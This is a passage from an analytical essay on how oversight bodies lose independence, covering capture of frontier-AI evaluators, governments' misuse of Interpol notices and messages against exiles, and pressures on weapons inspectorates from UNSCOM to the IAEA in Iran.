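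Cultural capture may be the greater danger. Many of the people qualified to judge a frontier model have worked at the companies that build them or have friends there. Amodei models his evaluators on bank supervisors, who are a discouraging precedent. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York at its request and found that its supervisors deferred too much to banks and were afraid to speak up. Regularly rotating evaluators between companies would help, as Tirole's model suggests, but evaluators who all came from the same laboratories could take their shared beliefs with them. A regulator could also be captured by people so convinced of disaster that they would block harmless work. It should therefore hire some staff who think the danger is exaggerated and some who think the companies are reckless, and have them write separate assessments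 before they confer.

Even an honest regulator can be too weak to be effective. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a different proposal, under which a government centre would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the rule would depend on the centre having enough staff to finish on time. A company that wanted a weak regulator could praise such a law in public and then lobby against the centre's budget, so what companies tell legislators about that budget would be better evidence of their motives than any essay.

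## How governments use Interpol against their critics

A government can misuse Interpol to pursue an exile without bribing or controlling anyone who works there. It only has to file a request that looks like ordinary police work. Article 3 of Interpol's constitution forbids "any intervention or activities of a political, military, religious or racial character", and Article 2 commits the organisation to the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But Interpol's staff have to judge each request largely on information from the government that sent it.

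### Three channels

Each member country has a National Central Bureau, an office that handles its police forces' dealings with Interpol. To get a red notice, a bureau applies to the General Secretariat, Interpol's headquarters staff in Lyon. A task force there checks whether the request follows Interpol's rules, and if it does, the Secretariat publishes the notice to all members. A red notice is a request for an arrest, not an international arrest warrant, so each country decides how to respond. Police may arrest the person at the border, or officials may refuse him a visa.

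A diffusion is a similar request that a bureau sends straight to countries of its choice. Interpol records diffusions in its databases and usually reviews them, but only after the other countries have received them, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *The Channel INTERPOL Has Chosen Not to Watch* (2026). A bureau can also message other bureaus directly over Interpol's secure network to ask for a person's address, for example, or even an arrest. Interpol's databases hold no record of such a message unless the sender copies in the Secretariat or agrees to have it recorded.

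In 2025 there were 27,525 new notices of all kinds and 30,015 diffusions, and there are tens of millions of direct messages a year. *Hong Kong becomes China's security "super-connector"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) puts the number of new red notices in 2025 at 19,568, or about 78 per working day, nearly twice as many as in 2015. Interpol told the French investigative outlet Disclose (*Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world's most repressive regimes*) that some 86,000 red notices are in circulation and fewer than one in ten are public. Many people therefore first learn of the notice against them from a border guard.

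### Igor Pestrikov's two years

Igor Pestrikov was a major shareholder in a Russian company that the government wanted to nationalise. The company produced magnesium and rare earths, partly for military hardware. According to Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol*, officials saw Pestrikov as an enemy, especially because his wife and daughter are Ukrainian. In June 2022 they accused him of abetting the misappropriation of funds, and he fled the country, eventually settling in France. Russia then sent out a diffusion, a request through Interpol for selected countries to arrest him.

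Interpol should have been unusually careful with this request, because in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, it began requiring its headquarters to approve every Russian notice and diffusion. Russia accused Pestrikov three months later, so his diffusion either passed this extra check or bypassed it. A false fraud charge is hard to spot from the paperwork because it can involve the same offence and laws as a real one.

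Pestrikov complained to the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files (CCF), a body of seven part-time members who can order Interpol to delete data. On 17 April 2024, seven months later, he learned that the wanted notice was gone. The CCF called the Russian information "formulaic" and said the case had a "mostly political dimension". It had met its nine-month deadline, but Pestrikov had been unable to leave France for nearly two years.

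Russia lost very little when the CCF ruled against it. A government that loses only the notice has little reason to hold back, unlike Becker and Stigler's officer, who risks a valuable job. The government can try again with another target the next day.

### When deletion comes too late

Other countries can keep holding someone after Interpol has withdrawn its request. Moroccan police arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur activist from China, at Casablanca airport in July 2021 on a Chinese red notice. He was flying from Istanbul towards Amsterdam, where he hoped to claim asylum. Interpol suspended the notice within two weeks, but Morocco's highest court still approved his extradition. In July 2024 the UN Committee against Torture found that handing him to China would breach the Convention against Torture. He was not released until February 2025, after 43 months in prison (Keith and Davies, 2026,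 *The Red Notice Trap*).

Eugene Lavrenchuk, a Ukrainian theatre director, spent 35 days in an Italian jail and then two months under house arrest because of a Russian diffusion. Democracies occasionally misuse the system too. Japan obtained a red notice in 2012 against the anti-whaling activist Paul Watson, who spent five months in prison in Greenland in 2024. Interpol acknowledged "political elements" in the case and deleted the notice in 2025.

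A notice can also be useful to a government that doesn't expect an extradition. Keith and Davies describe a Singaporean businessman, "H", whom French police detained in Bordeaux in March 2021 on a red notice that China had requested. In recorded calls, a senior Hong Kong security official told him that the notice would disappear if he returned. A French court refused to extradite him, and the CCF deleted his data in January 2022. According to China's own figures, its Sky Net campaign brought back 14,048 people from abroad in ten years, only 79 of them by extradition.

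Keith and Davies, like several of Interpol's other well-informed critics, are lawyers who represent people fighting red notices. Their cases show what can go wrong, but not how often. Keith and Davies acknowledge that not every Chinese notice is abusive and that nobody can calculate a rate of abuse from Interpol's published figures.

### The leak of January 2026

In January 2026, Disclose and the BBC reported on thousands of internal Interpol documents that contain some of the missing figures. In September 2024, Russia had more red notices in circulation than any other country. Tajikistan came third, China seventh and Turkey ninth.

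A large country with many criminals abroad will need many notices, so a high rank does not prove abuse. This could explain some of Russia's total, but it is a weaker explanation for Tajikistan, which has only about ten million people. Some Tajiks joined Islamic State, but Disclose found that the government also used false terrorism claims to track down dissidents.

The Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files (CCF) reviewed 194 files linked to Russia in 2024 and found that close to half broke Interpol's rules. The share of all Russian requests that are political may be different. People with strong cases and money for a lawyer are more likely to complain, which raises the CCF's figure, while others never learn that a file exists. Across all countries, at least 322 people had their files deleted through the CCF that year. Applications for deletion had increased fivefold in ten years.

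Turkey had a higher share of non-compliant files than most countries, according to an Interpol memo from January 2025, but it faced none of the "corrective measures" that Interpol uses against misuse. These measures range from closer monitoring to suspending a country's access to some services.

Some governments used Interpol tools that are less closely watched. Belarus reported a car belonging to the opposition activist Veronika Tsepkalo as stolen, and police arrested her in August 2024 as she tried to drive from Albania into Greece. Interpol later removed 83 vehicles linked to Belarus from its stolen-vehicle database. Russia used direct messages to ask Armenia and Germany for information about Armen Aramyan, an exiled journalist, without mentioning his profession. Turkey gave Russia detailed information about two opponents of Vladimir Putin, including Gleb Karakulov, a defector from the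 Russian president's security service.

The documents also show the first check working. Between January and April 2024, Interpol blocked fourteen Russian requests before they went out. Seven of them were against judges and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. Those seven must have been among the easiest to catch, since reviewers did not have to investigate who the targets were.

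Interpol did not answer Disclose's questions about Russia's conduct and would not say which countries had requested the notices in circulation. Its spokesperson told Tatlow (2026), in *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'*, that Interpol reviews every red notice carefully and that its data rules forbid it to publish figures for individual countries. The spokesperson added that naming the countries under corrective measures could politicise the process and damage cooperation against real criminals.

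The argument about cooperation has some merit, because a government that Interpol has embarrassed might stop sharing information about traffickers. The argument based on the data rules is weaker, because Interpol's members wrote those rules and can change them, and a yearly total for a large country would not identify anyone. Without publishing figures by country, Interpol also cannot show outsiders that abuse is rare.

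### Reforms, and a new decision to sell

Interpol has tightened its checks considerably since the mid-2010s. Under a refugee policy it began to apply in 2015, it generally removes a notice or diffusion against a refugee if the request came from the country the refugee fled. The policy helps people who already have refugee status, so it would not have covered Hasan, whom police arrested before he could apply for asylum in the Netherlands.

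The task force that Interpol created in 2016 to review notices and diffusions identified 2,462 non-compliant files in 2024. Reviewers therefore catch many such files, but nobody can tell from this count how many they miss. If governments sent 20,000 requests a year, 1,000 of them political, and reviewers caught nine out of ten of the political ones, 100 political requests would still get through each year.

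The General Assembly adopted a new statute for the CCF in November 2016, and it took effect the following March. The statute made the CCF's decisions on individual complaints binding on Interpol. The CCF's seven members are divided between two chambers, with the chair sitting in both. Five members decide the complaints, and three supervise Interpol's handling of data more generally.

The refugee policy also gave corrupt officials something to sell. In June 2024 Moldovan prosecutors, working with French, British and American investigators, announced arrests over an alleged scheme to get red notices blocked or deleted. Investigators suspected that wanted people had paid intermediaries to bribe officials in Moldova, partly to obtain asylum status for this purpose. Interpol said its own monitoring had found possible attempts of this kind in a small number of cases. If the allegations are right,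 an asylum official in one country could free a criminal from police attention in nearly all the others. A rich fugitive could easily pay such an official more than many years' salary.

Two Interpol presidents have been convicted of corruption in their jobs at home. Jackie Selebi, president from 2004 to 2008, went to prison for taking money from a drug trafficker while he ran South Africa's police. Meng Hongwei, a Chinese vice-minister who became president in 2016, disappeared on a trip to China in 2018. Interpol then received his resignation, and in 2020 a Chinese court sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison for bribery. His wife says the case was political, and whether or not she is right, Interpol could not protect its president from a member government.

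### Russia under extra checks

The measures against Russia in 2022 were the first that Interpol had publicly announced against a member. Interpol began to vet Russian notices and diffusions, and three months later it extended the checks to messages from Russian police. The diffusion about Pestrikov and the exchange with Turkey about Karakulov still got through. In January 2025 the Interpol department responsible for corrective measures was still recording "flagrant violations", including messages about people whose notices Interpol had already rejected.

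An internal memo listed Russia among six closely monitored countries in April 2025. Disclose later learned that Interpol had relaxed the checks, though one of its two articles says Interpol eased them and the other says it lifted them. Charlie Magri, a lawyer who used to work at Interpol, told Newsweek that the checks may have been at least partly lifted and that even specialists were unsure. Bromund's *Candidates Announced for Election to Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files*, which discusses the 2026 candidates, still counts Russia among the countries under corrective measures. A partial relaxation would fit all of these accounts.

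Because the measures are secret, a judge in Naples or Casablanca may not know whether Interpol distrusts Russian requests. A judge who knew that it did might examine one more carefully before sending somebody to jail.

### Messages that Interpol may not read

In November 2024 the General Assembly restricted the Secretariat's access to direct messages. The Secretariat may read a message only if a bureau has copied it in, if it has explicit permission, or after it "becomes aware of a potential violation" of the rules. A year later the Assembly put a similar limit on the CCF, in a package that passed 127 to 0 with two abstentions, according to INTERPOL's *Resolution No. 8* (2025).

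The EJIL: Talk! article by Magri and Ted Bromund describes how a government could exploit this. If Interpol refuses a red notice because the case is political, the government can message its counterparts the next day and ask them to arrest the same person on the same facts. Neither overseer will see the message unless someone alerts them, and the target will ordinarily never know about it. The condition for reading messages is therefore hard to meet, because reading them is one of the main ways to discover a violation.

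There is a reasonable case for some restriction on staff access to members' messages. Police forces might move sensitive conversations to private channels if they thought Interpol's staff could browse them, and Interpol would then know even less. Staff also couldn't read every message, since members were already sending more than 28 million a year in 2021 (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026, *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute*).

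But random checks could work without reading everything. If headquarters read one message in a thousand, it would read 28,000 a year, or about 112 each working day. A government that sent 200 political requests a year would have a

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

chance that at least one was in the sample. Over five years the chance would rise to about 63 per cent. Reviewers would also have to recognise the request as political, so these figures are upper limits. Still, a modest chance of exposure could deter a government if exposure led to a suspension of its access, and the new rules rule out this kind of check.

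### A slower CCF and immunity from lawsuits

The 2025 changes also gave the Secretariat 45 days to tell the CCF whether Interpol is processing information about a person who has filed a complaint. This is an improvement, since in 2024 some answers took up to six months, so the CCF could not meet its own deadlines.

Another change, which could cancel the benefit, requires the CCF to wait while the Secretariat assesses whether the data comply with the rules. The assessment has no firm deadline. Bromund, Magri and Grossman give the example of someone in jail awaiting extradition on an old red notice that the task force has never fully reviewed. The CCF's statute lets it order urgent measures "at any time", such as blocking the data, but the new rule might prevent it from doing so until the Secretariat has finished. That depends on how the CCF and Interpol interpret the two provisions, which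 seem to conflict.

Delay also matters legally, because people harmed by Interpol usually cannot sue it. International organisations commonly have immunity in national courts, and in 2022 a US appeals court upheld Interpol's immunity. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted such immunity, but an important factor in its decisions is whether the person has a reasonable alternative to court. For people who want a notice removed, that alternative is the CCF.

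Interpol's *Resolution No. 1* (2025) deals with a general agreement on its privileges and immunities. *The Need to Reject Interpol's Privileges and Immunities Agreement* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026) urges countries not to join, arguing that the agreement would help autocratic governments persecute people who have fled abroad. Interpol needs some immunity, because otherwise a hostile government could have its own courts order it to hand over files. But the wider the immunity, the more important it is to have a complaints body that can act quickly and see the evidence.

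Interpol was reviewing the CCF's statute again in 2026 and asked civil society for contributions in July. Bromund, Magri and Grossman took part in an earlier consultation and thought it had little effect on the final text. The most controversial change differed significantly from the version Interpol had asked for comments on.

### What the Assembly decided in Hong Kong

At a meeting in Hong Kong from 30 November to 3 December 2026, delegates from about 160 countries unanimously made the silver notice permanent. The notice asks countries to help trace a suspect's assets, and INTERPOL (2026) called it the first new colour-coded notice for over twenty years. In a pilot that began in January 2025, Interpol and its members issued more than 300 silver notices and diffusions concerning assets worth $2.5 billion, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *INTERPOL General Assembly wraps up in Hong Kong* (2026).

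Tracing stolen money is useful, but Ben Keith, of *The Red Notice Trap*, told Newsweek that the silver notices used for this have fewer checks than red notices and are easier to get and harder to remove. He expects banks to freeze or close accounts as soon as a notice appears, so a dissident could go bankrupt before anyone reviews the case. People on the Security Council's terrorism list faced a similar problem, although a silver notice does not itself require anyone to freeze assets.

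The Assembly also approved a common framework for catching fugitives, revised the quality standards for national bureaus, and endorsed a cooperation agreement with the European Union. The key resolutions that the Hong Kong organisers announced did not mention direct messages or the CCF's statute.

All seven seats on the CCF were up for election at the same meeting, as Red Notice Monitor's *The CCF Elections, Part 1* explained beforehand. Member countries nominated the candidates, and Interpol's Executive Committee, whose members come from national police forces, approved a list of twenty. This breaks Madison's rule about appointments, since the CCF's members owe their seats to the governments whose requests they judge. Even so, the CCF has not been docile. Bromund credits Teresa McHenry, the American who chaired it before the election, with dramatically improving its decisions and efficiency,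 and says nobody has questioned the integrity of its members during her term.

### The case for a fast network

Interpol exists because criminals cross borders more easily than police do. Even Disclose credits it with helping to catch Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić, whom a UN tribunal convicted of genocide at Srebrenica. Serbian authorities arrested both men inside Serbia, so Interpol's contribution is unclear. Its role is clearer in the case of Rocco Morabito, an Italian cocaine trafficker who escaped from prison in Uruguay in 2019. Police found him in Brazil two years later through an operation that Interpol helped coordinate.

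In 2026 investigators from 57 countries arrested 21 high-priority fugitives in a search that INTERPOL (2026) coordinated. INTERPOL's *Terrorism suspects among 65 arrested in Mediterranean border security operation* (2026) reports 65 more arrests, including those of terrorism suspects, in a border operation in the Mediterranean. It is unclear from these totals how many of the suspects police would have caught anyway. But a network linking nearly every police force in the world probably helps catch people who hide abroad.

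Expelling repressive governments would have a drawback too. Russia and Turkey have murderers and traffickers to find, and other countries want their help in finding fugitives who hide there. If a member could no longer send or receive notices, its dissidents abroad might be somewhat safer, but the country might become a refuge for criminals.

Slower checks could let a suspect board a plane before his notice appears, but another day or two of review will rarely matter for someone who has been on the run for months. Staffing is probably the larger problem. If each of the 19,568 red notices in 2025 had taken a lawyer one extra working day, Interpol would have needed about 89 more lawyers, assuming each works 220 days a year. That is a lot for an organisation with roughly a thousand staff at headquarters. Sandra Grossman, who represents people challenging notices, also blames the delays on too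 little money or priority for the departments that check notices.

Interpol could concentrate the extra work on people already in custody. Keith and Davies propose a rapid interim procedure for detained people who say that their case is political or violates human rights. The procedure would not delay the publication of any notice, and detained suspects could not flee while reviewers read their files. It might have spared Lavrenchuk some of his 35 days in jail, but it would have done little for Hasan, because Interpol suspended his notice within two weeks and Morocco still kept him in prison for another three and a half years.

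## How weapons inspectors lose their independence

Weapons inspectors depend on governments even more than Interpol's staff do, because they need governments to provide clues about where to look, experts and money, and to let them enter.

Inspectors get many of their best leads from intelligence agencies, which have spy satellites and defectors. An agency chooses what to share, so it can direct inspectors to a rival's laboratories and withhold what it knows about an ally's, and it may want something in return. Governments also lend experts to inspectorates (secondment). A missile engineer lent for six months will return to his ministry, which may ask him what he saw. A large contributor can put pressure on an inspectorate by paying its dues late or threatening to stop paying. The inspected state controls access to its sites, so it can admit inspectors who ask easy questions and keep the others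 waiting.

### UNSCOM and two kinds of eavesdropping

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and kept paying their salaries, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane.

Help from other governments made UNSCOM effective. The inspectors supervised the destruction of 690 tonnes of chemical agents. Iraq denied having made biological weapons until 1995, when UNSCOM used information from these governments to show that Iraq had imported far more food for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use.

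Iraqi security units hid documents and equipment from the inspectors, so UNSCOM wanted to listen to their radios. In January 1999 the Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq at UNSCOM's request to intercept the coded transmissions, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. The United States gave the intercepted information about weapons to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, but kept the rest, including information about Saddam Hussein's bodyguards and security services. Newspapers reported that this material helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998.

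The Clinton administration answered that UN resolutions called on states to help UNSCOM with intelligence. It said it had obtained the extra material while giving that help, and it blamed Iraq for using the same units to guard its weapons and its leader. There is some truth in this, since nobody could listen for information about one without hearing about the other. But the administration could have destroyed what UNSCOM didn't need.

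The Washington Post reported a separate operation in March 1999. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi sites, and in 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send the pictures to its Baghdad headquarters. According to unnamed US officials, the technicians also hid antennas in the equipment to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer notes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that, unlike the radio eavesdropping, this operation was unknown to UNSCOM and unrelated to banned weapons. Butler, his predecessor Rolf Ekéus and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all denied knowing of such an operation. The White House and the State Department would not comment directly, so the story rests on the newspaper's unnamed sources.

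Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who had led many of UNSCOM's searches, resigned in August 1998 because he thought Washington and the Security Council were holding inspections back. In February 1999 he charged that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM as early as 1992. His more serious complaint was that the United States had come to control the eavesdropping and used it for its own purposes. He did not object to intelligence as such, and had taken U-2 photographs to Israel for analysis with UNSCOM's approval.

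Even if Butler and Ekéus were honest in denying that they knew about the hidden antennas, they could still have run an inspectorate that helped one member state spy. They agreed to let only the Americans see all the radio intercepts, so UNSCOM could not check whether it was getting all the relevant material or what Washington did with the rest.

### What UNMOVIC changed

Iraq had already stopped cooperating with UNSCOM, and the spying reports gave other governments a reason to abandon it. The Council asked a panel of twenty to review Iraq's disarmament. Fourteen of the panel's members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so inspectors were largely reviewing their own work. Even so, the panel advised the next inspection body to employ its own inspectors wherever possible, rather than experts on loan, and to use monitoring only to carry out the Council's resolutions.

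In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The UN now employed and paid the inspectors, who were not allowed to take instructions from their governments. UNMOVIC's budget came from a 0.8 per cent share of Iraq's oil revenue under the Oil-for-Food programme, so no contributor could threaten to withhold it. Oil sales of $10 billion would provide $80 million. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but did not share any in return.

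The changes did not solve the problem of access. Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years and let it in only in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. UNMOVIC then carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months. It found no stockpiles, though it told the Council that Iraq had left many questions unanswered. UNMOVIC's independence helped it resist pressure to find weapons, but it could not stop the United States and Britain from invading in March 2003, before it had finished. Their own search found no stockpiles either.

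### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. The members re-elected him in May 2000 with American support, but by January 2002 the United States wanted him gone. It first asked Brazil to arrange his departure quietly, then lost a no-confidence vote against him in the Executive Council, which had no power to dismiss him. On 22 April 2002 a conference of the member states removed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

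Washington accused Bustani of mismanaging the OPCW's money, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002). The organisation could afford only 55 per cent of its planned inspections that year. The United States also said he had ignored the Executive Council, offered his inspectors for work in Iraq over members' objections, and threatened punitive inspections in five states that had complained to him about money and verification. A US official called his attempt to remove his Australian deputy the last straw.

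The charge of punitive inspections, if true, was a good reason to investigate Bustani, because using inspections to settle scores is an abuse of office. But the conference voted without an independent inquiry. Bustani blamed the cuts on years of underfunding and said the United States had imposed an inadequate budget in 2001. He later argued that Washington's real motive was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there and weakened the case for war. John Bolton, the American official who led the campaign against him, said the reason was Bustani's incompetence.

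The United States paid 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget. An OPCW official told Brugger that it had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. After the vote, a US official indicated that Washington would speed up its remaining payments. The United States could therefore cause the shortage of money that it cited as proof of bad management, though Bustani may also have managed the money badly.

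Removing Bustani required two-thirds of the states that voted yes or no, so abstentions did not count. The motion passed with the support of fewer than half of the 98 delegations. If 18 of the 43 abstainers had voted no, he would have kept his job. Many abstainers may have thought him a poor manager, but abstaining was also an easy way to avoid offending the OPCW's largest contributor.

Bustani challenged his dismissal before the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal could not review a decision of its member states, but the tribunal rejected this argument in Judgment 2232 of July 2003. It reasoned that international organisations cannot work properly unless their officials are independent, and that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head. If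 member states could end that term whenever they liked, the head would be exposed to pressure and political change. The tribunal accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after a fair procedure in which the official could answer the charges before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had faced vague accusations and had no such hearing.

The tribunal set the decision aside and awarded him his pay for the rest of his term, plus €50,000 in moral damages. It did not reinstate him, and the OPCW already had a new head. The OPCW had to pay, and the American share of the moral damages, at 22 per cent, would come to about €11,000. The ruling may not make later directors much braver, because it showed only that a director could win in court after losing his job.

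### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018 an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed the deaths on a chemical attack by the Syrian government and bombed Syrian targets a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the site. Syria and Russia said the rebels had staged the attack. So governments on both sides had committed themselves to an explanation before the inspectors began work.

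In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The evidence included two yellow gas cylinders, one on a roof terrace and one on a bed beneath a hole in the ceiling.

Two OPCW inspectors disputed how the organisation had reached its conclusions. Ian Henderson, an engineer who had examined the cylinders, wrote in an assessment leaked in May 2019 that they were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. The other inspector had complained in June 2018 that edits to a draft report misrepresented the evidence, for instance by leaving out how low the levels of chlorinated chemicals in the samples were. He also said that toxicologists had doubted that chlorine caused the victims' symptoms, and that American officials had visited headquarters to persuade the team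 that chlorine was the cause.

The OPCW appointed outside investigators, who reported in February 2020 that both men had breached confidentiality. They also found that Henderson had helped the mission but was not a member, and that the other inspector had left the OPCW in August 2018, before most of the analysis. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, said the two were not whistleblowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. Both rejected this account, and Henderson maintained that he had been part of the team.

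This inquiry into the leaks could establish who had taken part in the work and who had broken the rules, but it did not test Henderson's calculations against those of the experts the mission relied on. A separate OPCW team did much more of that testing in a January 2023 report. It examined the possibility of staging, rejected it, and found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people. Russia and the Syrian government of the time rejected the report. After that government fell in December 2024, medics from Douma said it had pressured them to deny that a chemical attack had taken place.

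The case for a chlorine attack, rather than a staged scene, is therefore much stronger than it was in 2019. Even if the OPCW reached the right conclusion, its managers may still have treated the dissenters unfairly. Courts often publish dissenting opinions next to their judgments. If the OPCW had similarly published the dissenters' technical arguments with a detailed reply, outsiders would have had less reason to rely on leaks.

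In October 2020 Russia invited Bustani, who had taken up the dissenters' cause, to brief the Security Council on Douma. Western members objected that he had left the OPCW long before the attack, and the Council voted six to three against hearing him, with six abstentions.

### The IAEA and Iran

IAEA inspectors had visited Iran's known uranium enrichment plants for years before Israel and the United States bombed them. On 12 June 2025 the agency's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. Iranian officials said the agency had provided a pretext for the attack. Iranian media also published documents that they said had been captured from Israel and proved that the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, had coordinated with Israel.

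Grossi denied that an agency report had caused the war and said the report contained little new. He also said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and that inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb. A director working for the attackers would probably not have said so while they were bombing. In October 2026 he repeated that he acted independently at the IAEA, according to Samozhnev's *Гросси пообещал проявлять независимость на должности генсека ООН* (2026).

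Inspectors returned for a while. Grossi told the Board in November 2025 that they had visited many of the undamaged sites, according to the IAEA (2025). But on 20 November, Iran cancelled a September agreement on how to resume inspections at the bombed sites, in response to a Board resolution pressing it to cooperate fully, as Davenport (2025) reported in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Nuclear sites came under fire again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

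According to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, by late 2026 the agency's inspectors had not entered any of the sites bombed in June 2025, and their only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. They had also never visited an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the first Israeli attack. The Jerusalem Post reported in *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant* that the agency does not know exactly where that plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. The agency's last estimate of Iran's highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025. By the agency's yardstick, that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

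In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, called its reporting "politically influenced". He argued that Iran had not suspended its obligations but could not carry them out safely under attack, and pointed out that the agency had itself withdrawn its inspectors for safety. This argument was strong while bombs were falling but weaker by November, when the United States, Britain, France and Germany cited Grossi's view that no technical reason prevented inspectors from returning. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while Iran faced military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

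Najafi also said that the agency had never reported the diversion of "even one gram" of nuclear material and that the Board therefore had no basis for finding non-compliance. But a state can break its safeguards agreement in other ways, such as failing to declare material or refusing a visit. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* points out that neither the Board nor the conference of members has ever agreed on a definition of non-compliance. This lets the Board respond flexibly to unusual cases, but an accused state can always say that the Board has changed the standard. Najafi's objection to the United States sponsoring the September 2026 resolution was stronger, since it had bombed the sites it wanted inspectors to enter.

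Iran's most serious charge is that information from inspections could reach the United States, which sits on the Board, and help it plan attacks. Iran made this argument in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). It also cited an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. By Becker and Stigler's formula, an inspector with a one in five chance of being caught would turn down $20 million only if his job were worth $100 million more than his next best option. Iran has not shown that any inspector sold information, but pay alone could not prevent it.

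Information can also leak when inspectors are honest. The agency's reports go to the 35 governments on the Board and often reach journalists immediately. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report that Reuters saw on the day it came out. The Board has also asked for these reports to include the locations of Iran's enriched uranium (IAEA, 2026). If inspectors found the missing stockpile in a tunnel, the United States would learn the tunnel's location through this reporting. Iran would have reason to fear this even if it had no plan to build a bomb, though a government with such a plan would make the same complaint.

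### Grossi's campaign for Secretary-General

During this dispute, Grossi was also running for UN Secretary-General. A candidate needs the Security Council's recommendation, which any of the five permanent members can veto. An agency head in that position has a reason to please those five governments, whose disputes his inspectors may have to report on.

There is no good evidence that his candidacy changed how much governments trusted the IAEA. In the Council's tenth straw poll, on 30 November 2026, he received seven votes of encouragement and eight of discouragement, three of them from permanent members, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The ballots were secret and nobody had to give reasons. Russia and China could account for only two of the three, so at least one came from the United States, Britain or France. That counts against the theory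 that he had won Western backing by being hard on Iran. By 4 December the Council had not chosen anyone.

The conflict of interest exists whether or not the Director General acted on it. The IAEA's members could prevent such conflicts by requiring a Director General to step aside before campaigning for another international post.

### Seeing less or looking like a spy

An inspectorate could avoid UNSCOM's troubles by refusing all intelligence, but it would find much less. Suppose one of 1,000 buildings in a country hides a weapons laboratory and inspectors can visit 100 a year. If they choose at random, they have a 10 per cent chance of visiting the right one. Now suppose a foreign agency gives them a list of 20 buildings with an even chance of including the laboratory. If they visit all 20 and choose 80 of the remaining 980 at random, their chance is

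0.5 + 0.5 × 80/980 ≈ 54 per cent.

The random visits add only four percentage points, but they also hide the source, as random investigations do in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model.

In practice, intelligence tips may be right much less than half the time. Blix said that only three of the Iraqi sites that intelligence agencies suggested to UNMOVIC yielded anything, and none yielded weapons of mass destruction. The IAEA showed that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. Inspectors can therefore expose errors in intelligence, but only if they agree to receive it.

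The Iranian case shows how using a government's intelligence can damage an inspectorate's reputation. In 2018 Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive, and Israel's prime minister publicly named a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. IAEA inspectors took samples there the next year and found uranium particles that Iran never credibly explained. The discovery contributed to the Board's finding against Iran in June 2025. The inspectors might never have gone to Turquzabad without the Israeli tip, but using it allowed Iran to present their work as Israel's.

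UNMOVIC's practice of taking intelligence and giving none back is probably the best available compromise, especially if inspectors confirm every tip with their own samples and seek tips from rival governments. However, intelligence agencies that get nothing in return may share less. The practice would also not have eased Iran's fear of being bombed again, because inspectors must still report to a Board that includes the attacker. The Board could ask only whether all the uranium is accounted for and let the inspectors keep its locations to themselves. Governments would then have to trust the inspectors about where the uranium was, which the United States might refuse to do for the same reason that Iran wanted the locations kept secret.

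## Great powers outside their own rules

On 17 September 2026, eight days after the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council, Russia and China vetoed an American draft resolution to keep a panel of experts monitoring the UN's sanctions on Iran. Eleven of the Council's fifteen members supported the draft and two abstained, as Lederer (2026) reported in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*. The sanctions stayed in force, but the experts' mandate was due to expire on 26 September.

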